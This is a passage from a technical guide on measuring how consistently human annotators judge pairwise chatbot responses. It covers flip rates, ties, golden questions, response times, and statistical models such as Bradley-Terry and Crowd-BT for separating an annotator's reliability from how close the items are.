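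The safest design swaps the sides of the two options on a random half of the repeats. If annotators flip more often on the swapped half, position explains the difference. A team can't make this check if it swaps the sides on every repeat or on none.

Some flips might be accidental clicks. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues had participants in their larger study confirm each choice in a pop-up window. Participants went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time, even on the pairs that divided people, so accidental clicks explain little of the instability there.

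### Whether to allow ties

Letting annotators mark ties removes many close comparisons from the flip count. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations and marked 39 of 96 as equally good. If they had been forced to choose, they would presumably have changed their choice on many of those 39 when shown them again.

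People seem to declare a tie when they find two responses nearly equal. Broukhim and colleagues had participants score each response from 1 to 100 as well as choose between them. When participants declared a tie, their two scores differed by three or four points on average. When they named a winner, the average gap was 42 points for written responses and 28 for spoken ones.

The team then needs a rule for an annotator who answers "A" on Monday and "tie" on Thursday. She has changed her answer without reversing her preference, and counting this as a flip will raise the reported rate, possibly by a lot. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and AI judges compared research proposals and gave exactly the same verdict about 64% of the time. They seldom chose opposite winners, and many of their disagreements involved a tie on one side. These disagreements were between judges, but one annotator's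 two answers may differ in the same way. It is best to report reversals separately from moves to or from a tie.

Forced choices suit a team that wants to estimate margins from flips, because the formulas assume two possible answers. If the team mainly wants to know which items are close, it can add a tie button so that annotators can mark those items at the first showing, without a repeat. However, an annotator can press the button to avoid reading, and if she presses it every time, her answers to repeated comparisons will match perfectly.

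### How many repeats to buy

An annotator who flips on 4 of 20 repeats has an observed flip rate of 20%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from 8% to 42%. A true rate of 8% would make her about as steady as someone with a margin of 3 on every item, while 42% would mean she is close to choosing at random. With 40 flips in 200 repeats, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 15% to 26%.

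Participants in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues spent an average of 79 seconds on each written pair. At that pace, 200 repeats would take one annotator more than four hours and cost about $53 at the participants' rate of $12 an hour. A company with thousands of items per annotator might accept this. A team with a small budget can pool its annotators' repeats to measure the dataset's flip rate, but it should not rank individuals on 20 repeats each.

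The intervals above treat each pooled repeat as independent evidence, but the result from 200 repeats by ten annotators may depend heavily on which ten people took part. *Distill, Debate, Discover* handles a similar problem by resampling whole topics at random thousands of times, keeping all the comparisons within each topic together, and recording how much the result varies. An annotation team can resample whole annotators in the same way.

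To estimate an annotator's overall flip rate, it's usually better to show many items twice than a few items many times, because a third or fourth showing mostly gives information about that one item. A team that wants to measure the margin of a particular item does need those extra showings. Boerstler and colleagues showed each pair of patients up to 20 times. This was feasible because each patient was described by only five facts, but few people would carefully read the same two long chatbot responses that many times.

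### What the published rates count

Suppose an annotator sees one item 50 times and chooses A on 43 of them. Her minority share, the fraction of times she gave her less common answer, is 14%. But if we pick two of her answers at random, they differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24). Researchers use words like "instability" and "inconsistency" for both numbers.

Keswani and colleagues report that participants changed their response 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. These percentages measure how often people departed from their own most frequent answer, so the chance that any two of their answers differ is higher.

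A group's average minority share doesn't convert exactly into a flip rate, because some people are more consistent than others. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the minority share was 12% to 14% on the pairs that divided people. Given the spread between participants, two answers to the same pair would have differed roughly 20% of the time. This is a little below the 24% for our single annotator, because some participants always gave the same answer while others split almost evenly.

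The minority share also depends on how many times people see an item. An annotator who is completely indifferent has an average minority share of 25% over two showings, 31% over four and 38% over ten, while her flip rate stays at 50%. Adding sessions to a study therefore raises the minority share even if nobody has become less consistent.

Cohen's kappa can also mislead by making the same data look worse than the match rate does. In the hate-speech study, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran report that two labels matched 74.5% of the time and that kappa was 0.49. These figures describe the same result, because kappa is 1 minus twice the flip rate when there are two possible answers and both are about equally common.

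A "flip" can also mean a changed verdict after the two options switch order. *Distill, Debate, Discover* measures the consistency of AI judges this way, so a flip there points to position bias as well as indecision.

### What repeat studies have found

The table below puts the main results on one scale, as the chance that two answers to the same item differ.

| Source | Judgment | Wait | Two answers differ |
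|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, pairs most people agreed on | Which patient gets the kidney | Up to two weeks | 1–2% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, pairs that divided people | Which patient gets the kidney | Up to two weeks | About 20% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, hate speech | Hateful or not | Two to eight weeks | 25.5% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, four tasks | Labels on disputed texts | Two weeks | 25.8% |
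| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which chatbot response is better | Three days | Up to 32% |

The four tasks were detecting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something. For each task, Abercrombie and colleagues picked 50 texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 25.8% flip rate is for hard material and would be too high for a typical dataset. The rate ranged from about 20% on the reference task to 31% on sentiment. Annotators were similarly consistent. The most consistent repeated their earlier label 81.5% of the time and the least consistent 67.5%, a spread not much wider than chance alone would give with 200 texts each.

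Abercrombie and colleagues examined whether ambiguous texts caused the flips. Two researchers sorted the texts into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, but the categories had no detectable relation to how often annotators changed their labels. This is weak evidence against ambiguity as a cause, because the two researchers agreed poorly on the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and such unreliable categories would hide all but the strongest relation.

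The kidney studies used a better measure of closeness, based on participants' own choices. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then computed a priority score for every patient. On the pairs that divided people, participants answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, whereas haste would have made those answers faster.

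Keswani and colleagues found the same relation between closeness and stability in their larger sample, but part of it is an artifact of how they measured closeness. When someone answers erratically, the estimated weights shrink toward zero, which makes every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues had avoided this by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) is closer to a developer's task, because participants compared chatbot responses to their own queries. Ten of the 87 participants returned after three days and repeated 75 judgments, favoring the same response in 51 of them (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when their first judgment was "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when it was "slightly better". All 75 first judgments named a winner, but a second judgment could be "about the same". The study doesn't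 separate those from reversals, so the true reversal rate may be well below 32%.

The noise model predicts that annotators repeat stronger preferences more often, but groups of 46 and 29 judgments are too small to establish this. The gap is 15 percentage points in the predicted direction, with a 95% interval from −7 to 37 points. That interval is too narrow because it treats 75 judgments by ten people as independent.

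More surprisingly, a quarter of the "much better" answers did not repeat within three days. If all of those were reversals, the typical margin behind "much better" would be only about 1.7, at which the worse response still wins about 15% of the time.

The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs because the weaker preferences were less consistent. This left 291 pairs and excluded more than half of the judgments that had named a winner. The evidence for this cutoff was the comparison of 46 judgments with 29. A test on strong preferences also can't show whether the model gives nearly equal scores to responses that people find nearly equal.

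Their reward model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices correctly, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves. But a model's accuracy can usually exceed that rate. An annotator who picks the better response 85% of the time agrees with herself only about 74% of the time, because both of her answers vary. A model that always predicted her usual choice would be right 85% of the time. The ceiling on accuracy would be as low as 74% only if every unstable item were an exact tie and every other item were perfectly stable.

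### Using repeats to monitor effort

In the monitoring scheme that Liu and colleagues propose, the match rate on planted repeats gives an estimate of the annotator's effort. She attends to a share η of her items and guesses on the rest, and δ/2 is the chance that her two answers differ on an item she attends to. The chance that her two answers to a repeated item match is then

1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2

With δ at 0.02, a fully attentive annotator matches her earlier answer 99% of the time, and one who attends to 80% of her items does so 89% of the time. A manager can solve for η from the observed match rate. The typical error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving the error requires four times as many repeats.

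The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the annotator's items and count how often they agree. Because careful and careless annotators look alike on close comparisons, the expert may have to label many items. Liu and colleagues estimated that on three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need an expert to check roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and is assessed weekly, the expert would have to redo roughly 10 to 50 percent of her work. The fourth dataset consisted mostly of clear preferences and needed far fewer checks.

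In the same calculations, repeats needed smaller samples than expert checks across a wide range of settings, with the greatest advantage on the dataset with the most near-even comparisons. Liu and colleagues simulated the matches using the formula above, with 10,000 trials per setting, and had nobody label anything twice, so the result holds only if the formula is accurate.

The single value of δ can be badly wrong for close comparisons. With the noise model's flip rate of 2p(1 - p), δ equals 4p(1 - p), which is 0.18 at a margin of 3, 0.42 at 2 and 0.79 at 1. At a margin of zero, δ is 1 and the term containing η vanishes, so the annotator matches herself half the time however hard she works.

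Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main calculations on pay, which means an attentive annotator flips on 1% of repeats. They also tried values up to 0.20, which means flips on 10% of repeats. On the kidney pairs that divided people, a participant's two answers to the same pair differed about 20% of the time, which would make δ 0.4 if everybody was attentive. A manager who assumed a δ of 0.02 would conclude from such a participant's 80% match rate that she had attended to only 61% of her items.

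Knowing the right δ would remove that error, but the manager would need many more repeats when δ is large. Suppose she wants to distinguish a fully attentive annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of items, and will accept a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. She needs about 50 repeats if δ is 0.02 and about 530 if it is 0.4.

Close comparisons also weaken the case against using experts. If a careful annotator's answer is a fresh draw each time, with probability p of choosing the first response, then 1 - δ equals (2p - 1)², and the corresponding term for an expert with the same probabilities is equal to it. A repeat therefore gives the manager as much information as a second opinion from such an expert. The repeat is still cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the number of items needed. Repeats have a statistical advantage when annotators hold settled views that differ from the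 expert's, which is the situation Liu and colleagues have in mind.

Their datasets can't show how often one person would waver, because the preference probabilities in them come from reward models, averaged ratings or scores by an AI model. Liu and colleagues use two responses to the question "What is the history of the bed?" as an example of an item on which committed annotators may disagree. Both responses cover beds from simple ancient platforms to modern mattresses, so an annotator could easily disagree with herself about them.

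The formula also assumes that an annotator either attends to an item at both showings or guesses at both. Someone who lapses independently on a fifth of all showings flips on 18% of even the easiest repeats. With δ at zero, the formula would give an attention rate of 64%, although she actually attends at 80% of showings.

These errors matter more when pay depends on the match rate. Liu and colleagues find that, as the number of repeats grows, pay that rises steadily with the match rate approaches the ideal contract faster than a bonus for passing a threshold. Under either scheme, an annotator with a batch of close comparisons can protect her income by always choosing the longer response, because her repeated judgments will then always match.

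The scheme is much better justified if the repeats come from easy items. On the kidney pairs that most people agreed about, repeated answers differed only 1% to 2% of the time, close to what Liu and colleagues assume. However, their procedure picks duplicates at random from everything the annotator has labeled.

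## Separating the annotator's share from the item's share

A manager who ranks annotators by flip rate is partly ranking the items they happened to receive. Liu and colleagues' proposed scheme has this weakness because it assumes the same expected flip rate for every attentive annotator. The manager can instead compare each annotator with others who repeated the same items, or fit a statistical model that estimates annotator and item effects together, but both methods require the annotators' work to overlap.

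### Three annotators and a 25% cutoff

Suppose careful people flip on 40% of close items and 5% of clear ones. Annotators A, B and C each repeat 100 items.

| Annotator | Clear items | Close items | Flips | Flips a careful person would make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 33 | 33 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 30 | 12 |

Annotators A and B are equally careful. B flipped nearly three times as often as A only because she received four times as many close items. C received the same mix as A but flipped on 25% of the clear items and 50% of the close ones.

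If the manager removes everyone who flips more than 25% of the time, she loses B and C. No cutoff can remove C alone, because B flips more often than C. Comparing each annotator's flip rate with the rate expected for her items flags only C, who flipped two and a half times as often as a careful person would have.

Chance is a poor explanation for C's result. A careful annotator judging C's items would typically make 12 flips, give or take about three, but C made 18 more than expected. Sixteen of those extra flips came from clear items.

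The adjustment is fair to B, but it makes carelessness harder to see in a batch like hers. If C had received B's items and worked just as badly, she would have flipped 45 times against an expected 33, only 1.4 times the expected number, and the count varies more on close items. A manager who ranks annotators by the ratio of actual to expected flips will therefore still be too lenient with careless annotators who have close items.

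### Where the expected rates come from

If several annotators repeat the same items, the manager can estimate how often people flip on each one without knowing beforehand which items are close. For each of the 100 items C repeated, she calculates the share of the other annotators who flipped. The sum of these shares is the number of flips to expect from C.

The manager has to leave C's own flips out of this calculation. Suppose only one other person, a careful one, repeated C's items. If the manager averages that person's flips with C's, the expected total rises from 12 to 21 and C's excess over it is halved.

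One other person per item is also too few for a precise estimate, because that person's total varies by chance as much as a careful annotator's, and she might be the careless one. With four careful people per item, the typical error in the expected total falls to about 1.5 flips. If one of the four turns out to be careless, the manager can drop her and recalculate.

Expected rates calculated this way only compare an annotator with her colleagues. If everyone guesses a fifth of the time, the guessing raises the expected rates and nobody stands out. The manager would notice the problem only on very easy items.

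Suppose annotator D is the only person who works in Portuguese, and she flips on 30 of her 100 repeats. Her items may be close, or she may be careless. Asking her to repeat more of them won't show which, because nobody knows how often a careful person would flip on those items. Somebody else has to repeat some of D's items, or D has to repeat some of theirs.

The overlap can be indirect. If D shares items with E, and E shares other items with the rest of the team, the manager can compare D with the rest of the team through E. But if two teams share no items, she can compare people only within each team. A flip rate of 15% in one team and 30% in the other could mean that the second team is less careful or that its items are closer.

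The shared items also need to include comparisons with a clear answer, because a hundred shared ties would formally connect two teams but show almost nothing about who was paying attention.

### Estimating annotators and items together

Many preference datasets never show an annotator the same item twice but do have several annotators answer the same item. Statisticians have long used disagreements between annotators to estimate how reliable each one is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and each observer's error rates together. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, also estimates each item's difficulty. Its formula for the chance of a correct label multiplies the labeler's skill by the item's easiness.

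A similar product appears in models of pairwise comparisons. Give each annotator a sensitivity, b, and let all annotators share one set of response scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(r_A - r_B)))

When the annotator's sensitivity, b, is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. When b is 0, she is equally likely to choose either response, however far apart they are, and when b is below 0, she tends to choose the worse one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) derive the formula in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* by letting the amount of choice noise differ between annotators. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 has twice the noise of someone with a sensitivity of 1. The model replaces the margin with the product b(r_A - r_B), where b belongs to the annotator and r_A - r_B belongs to the item.

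The manager needs the scores to work out each annotator's sensitivity from how reliably they chose the higher-scoring response, but she also needs the sensitivities to work out the scores, because she should give more weight to sensitive annotators. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) handles this circularity with expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between filling in unobserved quantities and re-estimating the unknowns.

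Their algorithm starts with every score at zero and every sensitivity at 0.8. In the expectation step, it gives each judgment a weight

w = tanh(m/2)/(2m)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and m is the current value of b times the score gap. The weight is 0.25 when m is zero and about 0.12 when m is 4. These weights come from a mathematical device, an extra random variable for each judgment, that replaces the awkward logistic curve with a quadratic one. The next step then needs only ordinary arithmetic and a set of linear equations.

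In the maximisation step, the algorithm updates the sensitivities and the scores in turn. An annotator's new sensitivity is

b = (sum of d)/(2 × sum of w × d²)

where d is the current score of the response she chose minus that of the one she rejected. Choosing the lower-scoring response makes d negative, and a choice against a large gap counts heavily against her. The algorithm then solves for the scores. Judgments by people with sensitivities near zero hardly affect them, and judgments by people with negative sensitivities count in reverse. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving.

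For example, an annotator might judge four items, each with a score gap of 2, and pick the higher-scoring response three times. If the scores stay fixed, the first update lowers her sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.60, and further updates bring it to 0.55. At that value, the formula gives her a 75% chance of picking the higher-scoring response, which matches her record.

Four judgments are weak evidence, so Shejole and colleagues pull every sensitivity toward zero, which affects people with few judgments most. With their default setting, the annotator in the example gets 0.42, but she would get 0.53 if she had made 40 judgments and been right just as often. Zero is also the value for someone who clicks at random, so a new annotator's low score may only reflect how few judgments she has made.

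### What the choices leave undetermined

Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether noisy annotators judged widely separated responses or careful annotators judged close ones. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. To get a single answer, Shejole and colleagues shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a standard spread, and adjust the sensitivities to compensate.

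This convention makes the numbers usable but adds no information. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.5 is half as sensitive as a colleague at 1 in the same fit, but the manager can't compare that 0.5 with one from another project. Like the item-adjusted flip rate, sensitivity ranks people within a pool and can't show that the whole pool is careless.

Flipping the sign of every score and every sensitivity also leaves the predictions unchanged but reverses the ranking, so the data can't show which direction is right. Jin and colleagues choose a direction by starting all sensitivities at a positive value, and they note that this assumes most annotators are trustworthy.

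Scores are also hard to estimate when too few comparisons connect the responses. If one group of responses never loses to another, moving the groups' scores further apart can keep improving the model's fit, so the scores grow without limit. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, keep the scores finite by adding an imaginary object that wins once and loses once against every real one. But where real comparisons are scarce, the imaginary ones largely determine the scores.

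Chatbot data have many such gaps because annotators compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so a poem about a goldfish is never compared with an answer about tax. An annotator who judges items from both prompts still links them, because her sensitivity is the same for both. But if only one annotator judges an item, and only once, her answer is compatible with any difference in quality between the responses and almost any sensitivity.

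### Noisier judgment or occasional guessing

The sensitivity model describes a careless annotator as someone who sees every item less clearly. Chen and colleagues describe her differently in their model, Crowd-BT. They give each annotator a probability η (the Greek letter eta) of answering the right way round, and assume she otherwise gives the reverse answer. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A, her probability is

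ηp + (1 - η)(1 - p)

An annotator with η = 1 is careful, one with η = 0.5 is guessing, and one with η = 0 always answers backwards, perhaps because she misread the instructions.

The lapse model assumes that an annotator sometimes guesses, whereas Crowd-BT assumes that she sometimes reverses her answer. The two models are equivalent when Crowd-BT's η is at least one half, because a guess is right half the time. For example, an annotator who reverses 10% of her answers has the same predicted choice probabilities as one who guesses on 20%. Only Crowd-BT can describe an annotator who is wrong more than half the time.

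*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents the lapse model and the sensitivity model as two ways to represent an annotator's commitment. For annotator C, the choice between them matters little unless the items are very easy. Suppose all her clear items have one score gap and all her close items another, with both gaps chosen to reproduce the flip rates of careful people. C's 25% flip rate on clear items then fits either a sensitivity of about 0.48 or lapses on about 25% of showings.

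| Item | Score gap | Flip rate of a careful person | C's flip rate if her sensitivity is 0.48 | C's flip rate if she lapses on 25% of showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1.0 | 40% | 47% | 44% |
| Clear | 3.6 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Blatant | 8.0 | Under 1% | 4% | 22% |

C flipped on 10 of her 20 close repeats, which both models predict well enough. On 50 repeats of items with an obvious answer, she would flip about twice if she perceives all differences less clearly, and about 11 times if she sometimes answers without looking, as the lapse model assumes. Crowd-BT, with η at 0.87, gives the same predictions as the lapse model.

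The models also treat a stray click differently. Under the sensitivity model, a careful annotator with b = 1 picks the wrong response at a score gap of 10 about once in 22,000 judgments. To fit one slip on such an item, the model has to lower her sensitivity or shrink the gap, and a lower sensitivity makes her look worse on every other item too. Crowd-BT can account for the slip by setting η slightly below 1. Crowd-BT or the lapse model is the safer choice if a team expects misclicks and skipped items, while the sensitivity model is better suited to skimming or lack of expertise.

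A team could estimate both a sensitivity and a lapse rate for each annotator in one model. It would need judgments on items with an obvious answer to estimate the lapse rate, and on moderately clear items to estimate the sensitivity. Most annotators probably haven't judged enough of either kind.

Even then, each annotator would have one sensitivity for all her work, so an annotator who judges poems well and computer code badly would get a middling value that is wrong for both. A 2026 statistical survey, which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the textbook, points out this limitation and describes extensions in which sensitivity depends on the type of task.

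### Tests with spammers

Researchers usually test these models by adding spammers (people or programs that answer without regard to the items) and checking how well each model recovers a known ranking.

Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators ranking 20 items. Three were accurate, and the other six had so little sensitivity that they would pick the better item at most 56% of the time, even on the most unequal pair. With roughly 300 judgments from each annotator, the plain Bradley-Terry model ordered about 92% of item pairs correctly, and the sensitivity model about 96.5%. When a third of the annotators answered in reverse, the plain model fell to 78% while the sensitivity model stayed at 96%. Crowd-BT nearly matched the sensitivity model in both tests.

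Modeling differences between annotators can reduce accuracy when they are all equally good. In a version where the annotators had equal skill and made about 76 judgments each, the plain model scored 91.0% and the sensitivity model 90.4%, because the sensitivity model also had to estimate nine sensitivities from the same data. Shejole and colleagues also found, in simulations without adversaries, that the plain model did better when judgments were sparse. The plain model may therefore be the better choice for teams whose annotators each judge only a few items.

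Chen and colleagues tested what happens when good annotators are in the minority. They simulated 100 annotators and 400 pairs of objects, with ten annotators judging each pair.

| Average chance of a right-way answer | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from trust in everyone | Crowd-BT, starting from five test items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
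| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The last three columns give the share of object pairs ordered correctly. In the bottom row, most annotators answered wrongly more than half the time. Crowd-BT followed the majority and returned a nearly reversed ranking, an example of the sign problem. Five items with known answers per annotator were enough to correct its direction.

The gains on real judgments are much smaller. In Chen and colleagues' reading-difficulty data, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Shejole and colleagues found that, on a version of these data, plain Bradley-Terry ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly, their own algorithm 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%. On about 250,000 judgments of which of two photographed people was older, the same three models scored 79.0%, 79.2% and 79.2%. The organisers of the photograph dataset had already removed annotators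 who failed on pairs with large age gaps, so few bad annotators were left for the models to detect.

Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the photograph data until they made up 44.4% of the pool. The spammers clicked at random, always chose the same side, or deliberately answered in reverse, and one test mixed all three types. The sensitivity models were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry got much worse.

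The evidence on people who always click on one side is less consistent. If the software shuffles the sides, their answers agree with the scores about half the time, so Crowd-BT should treat them as random. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, object that Crowd-BT can't learn anything from biased answers. They also criticise an earlier method that discards all the work of anyone who favors one side, because some people do so only when tired or confused. Their model, FactorBT, gives each annotator a probability of judging the items and a probability of following an irrelevant feature such as position. When they added always-left spammers to the reading-difficulty data, up to one for every real annotator, only FactorBT remained stable. Shejole and colleagues, who added spammers to the same data up to a slightly lower share,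 report that Crowd-BT was robust as well, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

These tests show that the models can find annotators who answer badly nearly all the time. C is a harder case because she answers most of her items properly. Age and reading level also have reference answers that don't depend on the annotators, so an annotator who disagrees with the reference is wrong, but there is no reference answer for which goldfish poem is better.

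### Stable tastes scored as unreliable

When the models have only one answer per annotator and item, they estimate each annotator's reliability from her agreement with the shared scores. An annotator with firm but unusual tastes often disagrees with those scores, and the model can only represent her as noisy or as giving reversed answers. Bugakova and colleagues acknowledge that people with minority preferences are neither spammers nor malicious, but FactorBT still gives each response only one score.

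Methods for training language models make the same assumption. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every comparison has one true preference, which annotators sometimes report wrongly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also assumes a single true preference. RE-PO combines Crowd-BT's formula with the language model itself, which predicts the preferred response from the text. Annotators don't need to judge the same items, because the model can make predictions for items that only one person has judged. But the estimate of an annotator's reliability then depends on how often she agrees with the model.

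For each judgment, RE-PO calculates the probability that the annotator reported the true preference:

c = ηq/(ηq + (1 - η)(1 - q))

Here η is the annotator's current reliability and q is the model's probability for the response she chose. Her new reliability is the average of c over all her judgments. The language model then trains on her choice with weight c and on the opposite choice with weight 1 - c.

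Suppose the language model gives the more popular response a probability of 90% on every item. An annotator who prefers jokes to rhyme picks the popular response on 60% of her items, and she would give the same answers next week. If her reliability starts at 0.9, each unpopular choice gets a c of 0.5, and her reliability falls to 0.79. If the model's predictions stay fixed, further rounds lower her reliability to 0.625 and c for her unpopular choices to 0.16. On those items, 84% of the training weight goes to the response she rejected.

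An annotator who shares the popular taste but guesses on three quarters of her items would also agree with the model 60% of the time. RE-PO would give her the same reliability as the annotator who loves jokes, 0.625, and the sensitivity model would give both 0.18. Planted repeats would separate them, because the guesser would change her answer on 48% of her repeats and the joke lover on hardly any.

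Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers annotators' true reliabilities under ideal conditions, including that the model's predictions already match the true preferences. The proof doesn't cover annotators whose true preferences differ from other people's. Cao and colleagues also report gains of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. A single judge's verdicts can show that training has become less noisy, but not whether the model has stopped serving people with minority tastes.

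If a fifth of annotators firmly prefer the funnier of two poems, a reward model meant to predict the population's choices should give that poem a 20% chance of being chosen. Treating these annotators as unreliable pushes the prediction toward zero, so the model understates how much people disagree.

A model could avoid the mistake by estimating each annotator's sensitivity from their own repeated judgments of the same pair, and using agreement with others only to estimate the item scores. Crowd-BT is not set up for this because Chen and colleagues assume that an annotator never gives both answers to the same pair.

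## Confirming inattention before removing an annotator

Annotator C flipped on 30 repeats when a careful person would have flipped on 12, so close comparisons alone don't explain her record. She may be answering without reading, but she may also have misunderstood the instructions or be working in her third language. Before removing her, the manager needs evidence that distinguishes an inattentive annotator from an attentive one who finds the task hard.

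### Questions with known answers

Lapses are easiest to detect on items with an obvious answer. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of her items will get about 10% of the obvious ones wrong, while an attentive annotator will miss almost none.

The manager can ask an easy question once and check it against the known answer, or ask it twice and look for a flip. With two judgments, the two methods are about equally likely to catch an annotator who guesses on a fifth of items: she has a 19% chance of missing at least one of two known-answer questions and an 18% chance of flipping on one easy item shown twice. But repeating a question can't catch an annotator who always picks the longer response, because she gives the same answer both times. A known-answer question catches her whenever the shorter response is right.

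In their 2025 paper on these "golden questions", Liu and colleagues give two rules for choosing them. The answer should be nearly certain, because a miss on a question that divides people may be thoughtful. The question should also look like the rest of the work, or annotators can save their effort for the test. To find candidates, they run a reward model over the unlabeled items and compute a certainty for each:

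certainty = 2 × |P(A over B) - 1/2|

The model's certainty is 0 when it gives the two responses equal scores and close to 1 when it strongly favors one. The company takes the items with the highest certainty, and human experts remove any that are doubtful. On most of six preference datasets, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the items in the most certain tenth. Even at that accuracy, the company still needs the experts, because a careful annotator who matched the answer key only 90% of the time would look just like one who guesses on a fifth of her items.

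Liu and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 people, who each chose the safer of two chatbot responses nine times. Two of the nine were golden questions, and participants knew that a bonus depended on a hidden check. The golden questions looked like any other item for half the participants and included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1" for the other half.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other items, people who passed | Accuracy on other items, people who failed |
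|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the disguised questions separate good annotators from bad ones more effectively. The gap in accuracy on the other items between people who passed and people who failed was 11 percentage points for the disguised questions and 7 for the instructions. But with 45 people per version and seven other items each, chance alone would typically make the two gaps differ by about five points. The argument for disguise is convincing without the experiment. The experiment shows why a manager shouldn't remove people for a single miss, since those who failed still answered more than four in five of the other items correctly. Those items had clear answers, so the results don't show how either group would handle close comparisons.

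Two known-answer questions are far too few to judge an annotator. Liu and colleagues recommend a pool of a few tens to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognize a small set. Suppose a careful annotator slips on 1% of these questions, and the manager flags anyone who makes at least two mistakes in 30. The check will catch 82% of annotators who guess on a fifth of their items and wrongly flag about 4% of careful ones.

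Known-answer questions and ordinary repeats flag different numbers of people. Health economists often use both in discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between options described by a few features, such as a drug's benefits, side effects and price. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian survey with 161 responses, 91% passed a test with an obvious answer, but only 77% gave the same answer to a repeated choice. Even if guessing caused every failure on the obvious question, it would explain only part of the 23% failure rate on the repeat: 9 percentage points if a few people did all the guessing, or 16 if everyone did a little. The other people who changed their answer probably found the choice close.

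A pass doesn't clear an annotator completely, because someone who skims can still do well on the easiest items.

### Whether response times follow difficulty

Attentive people take longer over close comparisons. A common explanation is that a person gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, which takes longer when the options are nearly equal. An annotator who clicks without reading has no reason to slow down on close comparisons. The manager should therefore check whether an annotator takes longer as comparisons get closer, and give less weight to her average speed.

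Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that people respond more slowly to closer comparisons, using 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. The original experimenters had set the angles, so the closeness of each comparison was known exactly. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But a single response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. A manager would need to average over many judgments to learn much about one annotator.

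Response times are much harder to interpret when people compare chatbot responses. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair of responses. They used agreement among the four as a stand-in for how clear the comparison was. Within a typical annotator's judgments, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only -0.08 with agreement. Reward models trained to treat fast answers as strong preferences did no better on a benchmark than models trained with randomly assigned preference strengths.

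One likely reason is that the recorded time also covered rating the strength of the preference, judging several separate qualities and justifying the choice. Even so, if most annotators in such a dataset show almost no link between time and difficulty, the lack of a link can't be used as evidence that any one of them was inattentive. A team that wants usable times should stop timing when the annotator makes her choice, before any further questions, and compare her times only with her own on texts of similar length.

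An annotator can answer quickly and still be careful, because a response may break the user's instructions in its first line, or she may remember the item from last week. A slow answer may be careless if she left the page open while making lunch, or waited before clicking because she knew the company was timing her. Response times are the strongest evidence of inattention when they are consistently too short for reading, on long, close comparisons as well as obvious ones, because nobody reads 600 words in five seconds and the first line is rarely enough to decide a close comparison.

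Xing also distinguishes comparisons that are hard because they are close from those that are hard because the relevant difference is hidden. Two medical answers may read equally well although one gives a dangerous dose. An annotator who doesn't know the correct dose may choose quickly and pick the other answer next time, and an expert who sees the error will think she wasn't paying attention. The annotator needs a reference book or a different assignment.

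Sensitivity varies widely even on a simple task. In the bar experiment, the size of the difference affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive participant's. Xing notes that attention, effort and eyesight could all contribute to this spread. A low sensitivity estimate therefore shows that an annotator's judgments are noisy, but not whether lack of effort is the cause.

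### What annotators read

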